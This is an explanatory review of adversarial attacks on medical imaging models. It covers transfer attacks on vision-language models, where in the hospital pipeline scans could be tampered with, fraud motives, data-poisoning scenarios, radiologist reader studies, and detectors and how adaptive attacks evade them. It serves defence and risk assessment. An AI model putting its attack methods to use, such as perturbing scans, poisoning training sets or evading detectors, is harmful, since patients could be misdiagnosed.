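One attack changes up to ten patches of background and leaves the diagnostically important part of the image alone. It alters the patches so that four public image-text networks represent those patches like a picture containing a false diagnosis. It also draws the networks' attention away from the important area. The researchers then tested the altered images on six other models, using 1,000 X-rays, skin images and other scans with a perturbation limit of 16/255.

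The attack scored 0.79 on InternVL and 0.75 on QwenVL, two general-purpose models, and 0.68 on the medical model BioMedLlama-Vision. It was less effective on models that reason before answering, scoring about 0.48 on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.39 on the medical model MedVLM-R1. Reducing the perturbation budget to 4/255 lowered the score on QwenVL to 0.43. Two defences that add noise or clean up the image also lowered the scores, to about 0.51 on QwenVL and 0.32 on BioMedLlama-Vision.

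The main comparison gives no score for unaltered images, so the models may have made some of these errors anyway. The result for GPT-5 is also uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues write that their attack nearly doubled the best earlier result on a combined measure of success and image similarity, from 0.225 to 0.408, but their table lists an earlier attack at 0.330.

White-box attacks do more damage. In *SafeMed-R1* (2025), PGD reduced the accuracy of ordinary medical image-text models to about 25% across eight types of image. The accuracy of a model trained on altered images fell only from 91.47% to 84.45%.

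### Do transformers resist better than convolutional networks?

In the segmentation tests by Malik and colleagues, the two transformers, UNETR and SwinUNETR, were the most resistant models on average. Their advantage was largest under PGD on abdominal CT, where they lost about 24 points and the convolutional networks lost 44 to 61. The gap nearly closed under the frequency attack on the same scans, and it shrank under PGD on other scans. On heart MRI, SwinUNETR lost 62.5 points and the convolutional UNet lost 64.1. On scans of head and neck tumours, all six models lost between 37 and 42. Both transformers also contain convolutional parts, so their better results can't be credited to the transformer design alone.

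Mamba models have no clear place in the ranking. The paper's abstract calls them the most vulnerable, but in its white-box tests SegResNet, a convolutional model, lost the most performance on average.

The ranking of small classifiers also changed under a stronger attack. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), a small transformer called ZACH-ViT had the best average rank under the fast gradient sign method, but a non-transformer model overtook it under PGD. Every model lost accuracy sharply under both attacks. Wang's results give no reason to trust transformers either, since all seven pathology models were transformers.

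### Research models and commercial products

None of these experiments attacked a product that a regulator had cleared for diagnosis. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are commercial general-purpose models, and newer versions have since replaced them. LLaVA-Med is a research model, although Loughzali and colleagues call it "deployed".

Wang and colleagues write that attackers without access to the model could compromise even diagnostic systems regulated by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). They infer this from attacks that transfer between public models. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* notes that the first AI diagnostic system the FDA approved for marketing detects diabetic retinopathy. Finlayson's and Bortsova's teams attacked models for the same disease, but they had built those models themselves.

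How well these results apply to a cleared product depends on how the company built it. If the company designed its own network and trained it from scratch on private images, an outsider's substitute model would differ from it in most of the ways that made attacks transfer less well in Bortsova's tests. If the company started from a public foundation model or tokenizer, the outsider could compute the attack on that public part, as Wang's and Loughzali's teams did, without seeing the rest of the product.

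## How could manipulation reach patients, and has it happened?

An attack can affect a patient only if someone gets an altered image to a model that helps decide that patient's care, rather than to a research model in a laboratory. A hospital scan passes through several computers on its way to a diagnosis.

### From scanner to report

A workstation beside the CT or MRI scanner controls the scan and sends the images to the hospital's picture archiving and communication system (PACS), which stores them and delivers them to the radiologist's screen. The radiologist's report then goes through a second system to the doctor who ordered the scan. An AI model may be part of the scanner's software, read images from the PACS, or run on another company's computers.

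Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019), in *CT-GAN*, mapped this network to find where someone could tamper with scans. An attacker who controls the archive can reach every scan in the hospital, while one who controls a single radiologist's computer can reach only the scans opened there. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) adds other weak points, such as the order for the scan and the software for writing reports. The table gives examples of people whose ordinary work would let them make a change.

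| Stage | What someone could alter | Who has access through their work |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | What the camera or scanner records | The clinic that owns the camera, technicians |
| Scanner workstation | Raw measurements or finished images | Technicians, maintenance engineers |
| Archive and network | Stored images, or images on their way to a screen | IT staff, the archive's supplier |
| Transfer to another institution | The copy that leaves the hospital | The sending clinic, a patient carrying a disc, a company running a drug trial |
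| AI model | The image just before the model reads it, or the model's answer | The model's supplier, the hospital's AI staff |
| Report | The written diagnosis | Radiologists, staff who can edit records |

An outsider who broke into one of these systems would have similar access. Mirsky's team tested this in a working hospital with its permission, using a medical dummy instead of a patient. They intercepted the dummy's CT scan between the scanner and the archive, and could read it because the hospital did not properly encrypt its internal traffic. The archive's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told them that its hospitals left this traffic unencrypted because encryption was "not common practice". That was in 2019, and some hospitals may have changed their practice since.

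A gradient attack requires access to the images and either the diagnostic model or a good substitute for it.

### Who might gain from it

Finlayson and colleagues looked for possible attackers among people who already handle the images. Their examples are hypothetical, and each assumes that an algorithm's output will one day determine whether someone gets paid or a drug gets approved.

The first example is a clinic that wants to justify more procedures. US dermatologists often earn a fee for each procedure, and a court sentenced one in Florida to 22 years in prison after more than 3,000 unnecessary operations. An insurer might respond by paying for surgery only when a model confirms from a photograph that the patient needs it. A dishonest dermatologist could then add faint noise to pictures of harmless moles so that the model approves surgery. If the dermatologist chose borderline cases,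 on which honest specialists disagree, a human reviewer would find it very hard to prove wrongdoing.

An insurer could catch someone who sent a photograph of somebody else's melanoma. Skin photographs, retinal images and X-rays are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so the insurer could compare each picture with the patient's earlier ones and with every picture it had already received from other patients. Faint noise added to the patient's own picture leaves the identifying features in place, so the altered picture would pass both comparisons.

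In the second example, a company is testing a cancer drug. Trials often use chest scans to measure how much tumour a patient has, and a regulator might one day require a model to make that measurement. The company could alter the scans to guarantee a good result, then publish them for anyone to inspect. Finlayson's team cite an estimate that the median cancer drug had brought in as much as $1.67 billion four years after approval.

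An insurer would have the opposite incentive to a clinic. If the rules required it to pay for eye surgery whenever a model confirmed diabetic retinopathy, it could alter the mildly positive images so that fewer patients qualified. Those patients would lose treatment they were entitled to, while the clinic's fraud would put people through surgery they did not need.

A year later, Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) returned to these motives in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*, published in *Science*. They stressed the competing interests in health care and the billions of dollars that could depend on a model's output.

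### The case that nobody would bother

Anyone who can alter a scan unnoticed can usually cheat in an easier way. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2025), argue that secretly changing an image to reverse a cancer diagnosis takes considerably more effort than changing the diagnosis in the medical record. People with the motives described above also have easier options. A clinic can bill for a procedure it never performed, a drug company could change the tumour measurements after the model produces them, and an insurer could dispute more claims.

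Ordinary fraud is common. In June 2026, US authorities charged 455 people in a single nationwide operation against schemes that had taken billions of dollars from public programmes, according to IBTimes UK's *How Greedy Medics Used the Homeless, the Dead and Anxious Teen Athletes* (2026). AI makes simple methods of fraud even easier. RecentlyHeard's *AI-powered Healthcare Fraud Has Insurers On Their Toes* points out that a chatbot can write up a procedure that never took place.

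Experience in other fields supports the sceptics. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that actual attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradients. They also examined about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that a security company's deep-learning detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the others, they found decades-old tricks.

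*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* also examines a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-place teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The paper does not reach a firm conclusion, however, and the researchers admit at the end of their slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in its title. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same argument about systems that detect network intrusions, on the grounds that a real attacker cannot see the gradients of a model in use.

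Raff's team add an argument about cost. Models trained to resist attacks usually make more mistakes on ordinary inputs, so if attacks are rare, the defence may do more harm than the attacks. Let *A* be the ordinary model's accuracy and *p* the share of its inputs that an attacker has altered. Assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, that attacks have no effect on the resistant model, and that all errors are equally costly. The resistant model is then worth using only if the accuracy it gives up is less than

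p × A

With 95% accuracy and 1% of inputs altered, the limit is 0.95 percentage points. If only one image in 100,000 were altered, the limit would be less than a thousandth of a percentage point, and almost any loss of accuracy would harm patients more than the attacks would. A successful attack might do more harm than an ordinary mistake, but even at ten times the harm, the limit would stay below a hundredth of a percentage point.

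### Where that case is weaker

Raff and his co-authors call attacks with full knowledge of the model impractical for the average organisation, but consider evasion by attackers with partial or very little knowledge realistic. They add that such attacks succeed much less often in realistic tests, with success rates of 33% or less in one set of experiments.

The argument from simpler fraud also holds only if the simpler fraud keeps working. In the dermatology example, the insurer asks for an image and a model's output because it no longer trusts the clinic's records. Changing the records would therefore achieve nothing, and altering the image might become the easiest way left to cheat.

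Phishing is also an imperfect comparison. A phisher works from outside and knows little about the detector, but a clinic takes its own photographs and can alter them without breaking into anything. To fool the insurer's model, the clinic would still need a good substitute for that model, or permission to submit images repeatedly and see the results.

Calculating a gradient is also taking less expert effort, because AI agents can now write the code. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) gave agents a clinical prediction model, patient data and written instructions for an authorised security audit. The agents had to write and run four tests, including the fast gradient sign method. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each completed all 18 of their runs, at total costs of $12 and $8 respectively, or less than a dollar per audit.

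The audited models used tables of patient data instead of images, and the agents had the model file from the start. The result therefore weakens the claim that using gradients takes too much effort, but it has no bearing on how hard it is to get access to a hospital's images or an insurer's model.

### What evidence would settle it

The two sides disagree mainly about how often anyone attempts such an attack, and nobody has measured this in medicine. An insurer or hospital could measure it by keeping a protected copy of each image from the moment of capture and comparing a random sample with the files that the model later read. If all 10,000 pairs in a sample matched, the true rate of tampering would very probably be below 3 in 10,000. If some pairs differed by a faint pattern that pushed the model towards a profitable answer, the sceptics would have to change their minds. The comparison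 would miss a patch on the camera lens, because the patch alters the image before the copy is made.

A contest could compare the money and effort needed to falsify records and to alter images. The organisers would give security testers the same access as a clinic's employees and ask them to get a false claim paid by any method they chose. Raff's argument would look right if they all falsified records, and Finlayson's would if they switched to altering images once the insurer started checking records against a model. Researchers have very little data of this kind. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from leading security conferences and found that only three stated a cost in money and none counted the human effort.

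The motives for manipulation in Finlayson's examples also grow with the number of insurers and regulators that let a model's answer decide a payment or an approval without a person looking at the image. If none do, those motives largely disappear.

### Has it happened?

As of December 2026, there appear to be no public reports of a gradient attack on a clinical system and no known cases of someone passing off an enhanced dataset as genuine. The second finding is weaker because incident databases mostly collect failures of AI systems in use, and no one appears to have systematically searched public biomedical datasets for signs of enhancement.

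Other attacks on health care are well documented. Healthcare in Europe cites at least 289 cybersecurity incidents at European Union health-care providers in 2024, and 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US health organisations in 2025. Ransomware can delay a diagnosis by locking scans, but this is very different from secretly changing a model's output for those scans.

Fraud with AI-generated material has also begun to appear. An executive at Highmark, a US insurer, told RecentlyHeard that the company was starting to see criminals use AI against insurers. Highmark is adding a tool that checks medical images for pixel-level anomalies. UPMC, a large health system in Pennsylvania, said it had not seen a significant number of AI-generated fraud attempts, and neither organization mentioned gradient-based attacks.

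Some alarming accounts are hypothetical. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) opens with an invented example in which a radiology model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients because an insider slipped about 250 poisoned images into a training set of a million. The article then describes eight attack scenarios, which it labels as projections rather than documented incidents. Interviewed for Karolinska Institutet's *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), Abtahi said he was not suggesting that such attacks were currently happening.

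Abtahi's team cite experiments in which 100 to 500 poisoned examples were often enough to compromise a model. They point out that technicians, data analysts and research coordinators could add that many during their normal work. Raff's team rate poisoning as unrealistic for most organisations, partly because it often proves ineffective in careful tests. Abtahi's team estimate that a hospital would commonly take 6 to 12 months to notice poisoning, but this is a guess because there are no real cases to measure.

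| | Where it took place | Gradient used against a diagnostic model? |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware, data breaches and billing fraud | Real hospitals, clinics and insurers | None known |
| Interception of a dummy's CT scan by Mirsky's team | A real hospital, as an authorised test | No |
| Evasion attacks by Finlayson's team | A laboratory | Yes, on models the team had built |
| Enhancement attacks by Rosenblatt's team | A laboratory | Yes, to alter research data, which the team disclosed |
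| Poisoning scenarios by Abtahi's team | On paper | No |

The lack of known cases is some evidence that gradient attacks are rare, but it does not rule them out. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs the security committee of the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine, told Healthcare in Europe that there were no published data on successful attacks of any kind on radiology departments specifically, but he believed such attacks had increased exponentially since 2000. If there are no published data even on attacks that shut a department down, a faint change to a few images could easily go unrecorded.

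### What radiologists notice

Researchers have tested whether doctors can spot tampering, but mostly with changes to visible anatomy. Mirsky's team used a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which one network makes fake images while another learns to tell them from real ones. "Adversarial" here refers to the contest between the two networks, not to adversarial examples. Their software replaced a small cube of a lung scan with either a convincing tumour or healthy-looking tissue, without using the gradient of any diagnostic model.

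Three radiologists first read 80 scans without knowing that anyone had tampered with them. Thirty had tumours added, 30 had real tumours removed, and 20 were untouched. The radiologists diagnosed cancer in 89 of 90 readings of the scans with added tumours, and agreed that a third of these patients needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. They missed the cancer in 81 of 90 readings (90%) of the scans with tumours removed, although the paper's introduction gives 94%.

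The researchers then told the radiologists about the attack and gave them 20 more scans. The radiologists still misdiagnosed 60% of the patients with added tumours and 87% of those with tumours removed. The second set contained only five scans of each kind, so these percentages are rough.

An AI model for lung cancer screening did no better, reporting cancer in all 30 scans with added tumours and missing it in 26 of the 30 with tumours removed. Cruder forgeries were much easier to catch. When the researchers pasted tumours from other scans into ten healthy ones, a radiologist who knew about the tampering identified all ten, but also called three of ten genuine scans fake.

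*A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* (Zhou, Zuley and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar experiment with mammograms. A GAN added or removed cancerous tissue, and a diagnostic model then misclassified 251 of the 363 cases it had originally got right. The attack succeeded in 95.5% of cases when it removed cancer and 65.5% when it added it.

Five breast radiologists then judged whether images were real or fake, without having to make a diagnosis. Afterwards they studied 100 pairs of original and altered images and repeated the task with new images.

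| Radiologist's experience | Fakes identified, before training | Fakes identified, after | Real images recognised, before training | Real images recognised, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Less than 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Training clearly helped two of the five radiologists find more fakes, but one of those two also became much more suspicious of real images. The least experienced radiologist got worse at finding fakes.

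Half of the images in this test were fake, which makes the radiologists look more useful as a defence than they would be in practice. Before training, the best radiologist in the table caught 71% of fakes and recognised 94% of real images. If 10 of every 10,000 mammograms were fake, a radiologist with those rates would find about 7 of the 10 but wrongly question about 600 genuine mammograms, more than most hospitals could investigate.

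Completely artificial X-rays were also hard to recognise in a study described in *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Seventeen radiologists looked at 264 X-rays, half of them made by AI. Before they knew the study's purpose, only 41% noticed the fakes, according to The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists*. Once warned, they told real from fake with an average accuracy of 75%. RSNA adds that years of experience made no difference, though specialists in bones and joints did better than others.

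### When the picture looks normal

Zhou and colleagues consider faint perturbations easier for an expert to catch than forged tumours, because noise that affects only the model leaves the patient's real anatomy visible. A radiologist who reads the scan independently can see a healthy lung even when the model classifies it as collapsed. If a forger adds a tumour to the scan, however, the doctor may make the same false cancer diagnosis as the model, and their agreement makes the error more convincing.

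The radiologist would catch the wrong answer but might not realize that an attack caused it. Diagnostic models make mistakes every day without any tampering, so few people would suspect an attack after one more.

This protection works only if someone reads the image and is willing to overrule the model. If the model sorts the queue, a manipulated scan may be placed last and go unread for hours. If the model works without a doctor, as the US Food and Drug Administration first allowed for an imaging system in 2018, there may be no one to check its answer against the image. In a borderline case, a doctor may reasonably defer to a model that seems very confident, and white-box PGD made the models in Finlayson's experiment almost completely confident in their wrong answers.

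Changes to data that are too small for people to notice can still alter the image they see. In the MRI experiments by Buğday's team, faint changes to the raw measurements made a network produce an image with a line that was not in the patient. A radiologist would then be reading a false image, as the readers of Mirsky's forged scans were.

The reader studies therefore provide little evidence of how well doctors would cope with a gradient attack. They tested whether people could recognise forged anatomy, but a doctor facing a faint perturbation would need to trust their own reading over a model's. To measure whether doctors would do this, researchers would have to show radiologists perturbed images along with the model's wrong answers, and compare their diagnoses with those they make unaided.

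### From an enhanced dataset to a patient

An enhanced dataset could affect patients without anyone tampering with a hospital's computers or its patients' scans. Once other researchers have reproduced the false accuracy of a model trained on the dataset, a company or hospital might turn that model into a test, and doctors would then rely on a test that doesn't work.

Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 10%, or 100, have the disease. The developers believe the test has a sensitivity of 99% (it detects 99% of people with the disease) and a specificity of 99% (it clears 99% of people without it). In reality, both figures are 50%, so the test is no better than tossing a coin.

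| Result for 1,000 people | What the developers expect | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive result | 99 | 50 |
| Ill, negative result | 1 | 50 |
| Healthy, positive result | 9 | 450 |
| Healthy, negative result | 891 | 450 |
| Chance that a person with a positive result is ill | 92% | 10% |
| Chance that a person with a negative result is ill | 0.1% | 10% |

The 450 false alarms could lead to needless scans, biopsies or drugs. The 50 missed patients may be worse off, because a doctor who trusted the published figures would tell them that their chance of having the disease was about 1 in 900, when it was still 1 in 10. The doctor learns nothing about any patient from the test, because people with positive and negative results are equally likely to be ill.

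The 50% figure is an assumption representing a test with no value. It is unrelated to the roughly 50% accuracy of Rosenblatt's classifiers on the original data. If the model still had some predictive value, the damage would be smaller.

A test based on manipulated results could cause harm before any hospital used it. A company might use it to choose participants for a drug trial, or a funding body might drop a more honest project with less impressive results. These harms are more likely for now because diagnosing psychiatric illness from connectomes, the task in the main enhancement experiment, is still at the research stage.

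Peer reviewers might stop the model before it reached patients if they found 99% accuracy implausible, but a careful attacker could aim for 85% instead. Running the published code on the published data would only reproduce the false result.

The first check likely to catch the manipulation is a small trial on patients whose data the attacker never handled. Among 20 people known to have the disease, a test with 99% sensitivity would miss three or more in only about one of every 1,000 such trials, while a worthless test of the kind in the table would miss about ten. A developer who tried the model on patients from one other hospital would probably discover the problem within a day.

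If everyone skipped that step, the hospital could still notice too many positive results before anyone knew the true diagnoses. It would see about 10 among its first 20 patients, when it should expect about 2.

Counting alarms would catch some bad models slowly and miss others. If a model called everybody healthy, the hospital would need to see about 60 patients without an alarm before chance became a very unlikely explanation. A model that flagged 108 of the 1,000 people at random would raise exactly the expected number of alarms. The hospital would discover the problem only by following those people up and finding that about 11 of them were ill instead of 99.

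## Can manipulated images be detected?

A detector is a separate program that checks each image for manipulation before anyone relies on the diagnostic model's answer. It does not change the diagnostic model. The *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* notes that a detector can reject a manipulated image but cannot supply the right diagnosis, so someone still has to read the scan.

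Many detectors use numbers computed inside the diagnostic model. A deep network converts an image into successive lists of numbers, called features, and bases its answer on the last list, which had 128 numbers in the models that Ma and colleagues built. Two X-rays of collapsed lungs usually produce similar lists, so a detector can look for manipulation by measuring how far a new scan's list is from those of ordinary scans. The comparison requires unaltered scans, which the recipient of an enhanced dataset does not have.

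### Measuring how unusual an image is

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, used a score called kernel density:

1. The software runs the image through the diagnostic model and records its features and the predicted category.
2. It measures the distance *d* between those features and the features of each training image in that category.
3. It converts each distance into a closeness value, exp(−d²/σ²), which is 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as the distance grows.
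4. It averages these values and flags the image if the average is below a threshold.

If an attack makes a model call a healthy retina diseased, the software compares that retina with genuinely diseased ones. It uses the predicted category because Feinman and colleagues expected the attack to push the image out of the healthy group and towards the diseased group without quite reaching it.

Suppose the bandwidth σ is 1 and the category has only three training images. A genuine scan lies at distances of 0.5, 0.8 and 1.0 from them, so its average closeness is 0.56. A manipulated scan lies at 2.5, 3.0 and 3.2, so its average is about 0.0007. The gap between these averages depends heavily on σ. With σ = 10, they would be 0.99 and 0.92, and with σ = 0.1 both would be practically zero.

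The score works poorly when a manipulated image ends up very close to real images of the wrong category. For those cases, Feinman's team added a second measure. They ran each image through the network 50 times with random parts of the network switched off, and recorded how much the answers varied. The two measures together reached an AUC of 0.926 on handwritten digits.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, replaced the comparison with every training image by a comparison with each category's average. They used the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

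D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here *f* is the image's list of features, *μ* is the average list for a category, and *Σ* is the table of variances and covariances, which all categories share. The software calculates the image's distance to every category and flags the image if the smallest distance is too large.

Dividing by the variances makes the same shift count for more in a feature that varies little. Suppose two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. An image that is 2 units from the average on only the first feature has D² = 1, which is ordinary, while an image that is 2 units from the average on only the second has D² = 16, which is very unusual.

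Lee and colleagues built a detector that combines scores from several layers of the network. On small photographs, it found 95.8% of images altered with the Carlini-Wagner attack, at a setting that wrongly flagged 5% of unaltered ones.

A third score, local intrinsic dimensionality, uses only the distances from an image to its *n* nearest neighbours, r₁ to rₙ:

LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / rₙ))

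If an image's four nearest neighbours are at distances of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the score is about 1.7. If they are at 3.7, 3.8, 3.9 and 4, it is about 26. A high score means that none of the nearest neighbours is much closer to the image than the others, which can happen when an attack has moved the image away from ordinary ones.

### Near-perfect scores on medical images

Ma and colleagues tested detectors on the retinal, chest and skin models they had attacked. They altered correctly classified images with the fast gradient sign method, PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and the basic iterative method, which is closely related to PGD. They trained each detector on one set of original and altered images and tested it on another. The test sets came from 2,129 retinal photographs, 1,677 X-rays and 107 skin images.

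The detectors tested included kernel density, local intrinsic dimensionality, and a standard classifier given the raw features, both unchanged and rounded to coarse levels. The table gives each detector's lowest AUC across the four attacks.

| Detector | Retina | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Raw features | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.987 |
| Rounded features | 0.989 | 0.876 | 0.865 |
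| Local intrinsic dimensionality | 0.942 | 0.784 | 0.648 |

The kernel density detector scored above 0.99 on all twelve combinations of medical image set and attack. Ma and colleagues report that such detectors often scored below 0.80 on ordinary photographs against some of the same attacks.

The fast gradient sign method, the weakest of the four attacks, was the hardest to detect, probably because a single step moves the features less than 20 or 40 steps do. Detection by local intrinsic dimensionality scored at least 0.92 against the other three attacks.

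Ma's team also trained detectors on images from one attack and tested them on images from the other three. Every AUC was 1.00. But the team made the training and test images from the same original pictures, so the training data included the unaltered versions of the test images. That could have made the task easier, so these scores are weaker evidence than those in the table.

### Why attacked medical images stand out

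The sensitivity that makes medical models easy to fool also makes the standard attacks on them easy to detect. Ma and colleagues found that a medical image typically activates only a small part of a network's deeper layers, while a photograph of an everyday object activates a large part. A small disturbance is easier to notice in the simpler pattern. They also mapped which parts of each image most influenced the network's answer. In a photograph of a cat, an attack moved the most influential area from the cat's ear to its face, while in medical images it moved from the diseased area to areas unrelated to the diagnosis.

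Yao, He and colleagues (2020), in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, gave a more mathematical explanation. The last step of a two-category network is a logistic regression on the features. When an attacker pushes the answer towards category 1, each step raises or lowers feature *i* in proportion to

(1 − p₁) × (wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₀)

where *p₁* is the probability of category 1 and the *w* values are the weights that connect the feature to each category. The weights never change during an attack. Only the first factor does, and it is the same for every feature, so the gradient pushes the features in one fixed direction from the first step to the last.

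An attack that keeps pushing a scan's features along a single line moves them to a region where real scans are rare, because real diseased scans differ from healthy ones in more varied ways. PGD does not take smaller steps as the model becomes more confident, because it uses only the signs of the gradient.

The attacker can change the features only by changing pixels, so the features follow this line only approximately. Yao's team measured how the features moved and found that different attacks, and different steps of the same attack, pushed them in similar directions. This would explain why a detector trained on one attack could recognise the others.

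### Attacks that take the detector into account

The fixed direction is typical of standard attacks, but an attacker doesn't have to keep it. Yao and colleagues and *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) both report that detectors with near-perfect scores, for medical images and ordinary photographs, have failed against attacks designed to evade them. NIST cites research showing that detecting manipulated inputs is as hard as building a model that withstands them.

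An AUC of 0.99 against standard attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety against an attacker who knows that a detector is in use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call tests against attackers unaware of the defence "of very limited utility". They advise researchers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to try as hard as possible to break it themselves before publishing. An evaluation with many attacks can still be narrow if the attacks are similar. Ma's four attacks were less varied than they sound, because two of them, the basic iterative method and PGD, are nearly identical apart from PGD's random starting point.

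An attack may also fail because the researchers made a mistake in it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a check for this. Researchers modify the defended model so that a manipulated image that fools it is certain to exist, then test whether their attack finds one. If it does not, the attack's failure against the original model is not evidence that the defence works.

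Researchers have tested some medical detectors against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *Medical Aegis*, Yao, He and Zhou (2021) compressed each image to remove fine detail, then applied a detector that they had trained against repeated attempts to fool it. They tested it on retinal photographs and chest X-rays, including against an attacker who knew all the detector's parameters. Its AUC never fell below 0.98 under the adaptive attacks.

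That is much better evidence than a test with standard attacks alone. However, a standard Carlini-Wagner attack lowered the AUC on retinal photographs to 0.923, further than any adaptive attack did. This looks odd because adaptive attacks use more information, and Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that they do better than all others. The two kinds of attack limited the change to the image in different ways, which may explain the difference. It could also mean that a better adaptive attack exists.

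### A 2026 detector for radiological images

*Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) describes a more recent detector that needs no training. It adds random noise to an image and measures how much the diagnostic model's answer changes. The noise disrupts the precise pattern that an attack depends on, so the answer for a manipulated image should shift back towards the correct diagnosis, while the answer for a genuine image should barely change.

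The study focused on "directional" attacks, which push a model towards a chosen wrong answer. All its models sorted inputs into two categories, so each input had only one possible wrong answer, and a directional attack was the same as any other.

The study used children's chest X-rays, brain MRI scans and retinal photographs, with three networks for each image type. The four attacks were the fast gradient sign method, the basic iterative method, projected gradient descent (PGD) and DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer. The detector added noise to each image eight times, took the median result, and flagged the image if the model's output changed by more than twice the standard deviation of the changes in unaltered images. The table gives averages over the four attacks, with noise of strength 0.03.

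| Network | Chest X-ray: detected / false alarms | Brain MRI: detected / false alarms | Retina: detected / false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50V2 | 99.1% / 2.5% | 97.9% / 2.2% | 93.0% / 4.3% |
| InceptionV3 | 96.3% / 3.7% | 98.1% / 1.8% | 93.7% / 4.4% |
| ViT-B16 | 92.2% / 4.0% | 94.1% / 2.2% | 89.0% / 2.3% |

Overall, the method detected 94.8% of manipulated images and wrongly flagged 3.0% of genuine ones. The "up to 99.8%" in the paper's abstract is the single best result, for DeepFool on brain scans. The worst was 81.7%, for the fast gradient sign method on retinal photographs.

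These figures exclude attacks that failed to change the model's answer. That is reasonable for judging how well patients are protected, since a failed attack does not cause a misdiagnosis. In one chest X-ray test that included failed attacks, the detection rate was 86.1%. The researchers also stopped their step-by-step attacks as soon as the answer changed, so those attacks were among the mildest that could succeed.

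Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska describe their method as resistant to adaptive attacks, and write of an "inability to craft an adaptive attack", but they did not test one. They argue that noise destroys information and is therefore hard to plan for. Without a test, the claim remains unproven, since earlier detectors also looked convincing until somebody tried to get past them. Such a test is a normal thing to ask for. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026), which presents a detector for non-medical images, includes an attack that takes the detector into account. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska acknowledge that their noise method also works poorly against patches, but they expect people to notice a patch on a scan.

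### How many false alarms would a hospital get?

At a hospital that takes 100,000 scans a year, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of genuine scans would raise about 1,000 false alarms annually. That is about four every working day, even if nobody ever attacks the hospital.

The next table assumes that ten of the 100,000 scans are manipulated and that the detector catches all ten. The number ten is invented.

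| False-positive rate | Genuine scans flagged per year | Share of flagged scans that are manipulated |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, a setting used to evaluate Medical Aegis | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 5%, as in Lee's photograph test | 5,000 | 0.2% |
| 3%, the average for the noise method | 3,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 50% |

AUC summarizes a detector's performance across all false-positive rates, so an AUC of 0.99 does not mean a false-positive rate of 1%. If the scores of genuine and manipulated images both followed bell curves of the same width, a detector with that AUC would catch about 83% of manipulated images at a 1% false-positive rate, and only about 58% at 0.1%. This is why Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to publish the whole curve of detection rate against false-positive rate.

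Very low false-alarm rates are also hard to prove. Even if a detector raised no false alarms on 2,129 genuine retinal photographs, the size of Ma's largest test set, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.14%, or 140 false alarms a year at this hospital. To show the rate was below 0.01%, researchers would need about 30,000 genuine scans with no false alarms.

A detector makes more sense where someone has a reason to cheat. Suppose an insurer checks 1,000 photographs that clinics have sent to justify surgery, and 20 are manipulated. If the detector caught all 20 and had a 1% false-positive rate, it would also flag about 10 genuine photographs, so about two in three flags would be correct.

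### What to do with a flagged scan

The safest response to an alarm is to set the model's answer aside and have a radiologist read the scan without seeing that answer. The patient can then usually get a correct diagnosis before anyone knows whether the alarm was real. If each extra reading took five minutes, 1,000 false alarms a year would take about 83 hours. The added burden would be small where a radiologist already reads every scan. It would be larger in a clinic that uses the model without a doctor, because each flagged patient would need a referral.

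The hospital can compare the flagged file with the copy on the scanner workstation. If they differ in a way that normal processing does not explain, security staff should find out where the change happened and check other scans that took the same route. If they match, the alarm was probably false, although someone could have altered the image before the workstation saved it. A repeat scan might settle the question, but a repeat CT or X-ray exposes the patient to more radiation, which is hard to justify when 99% of alarms are false.

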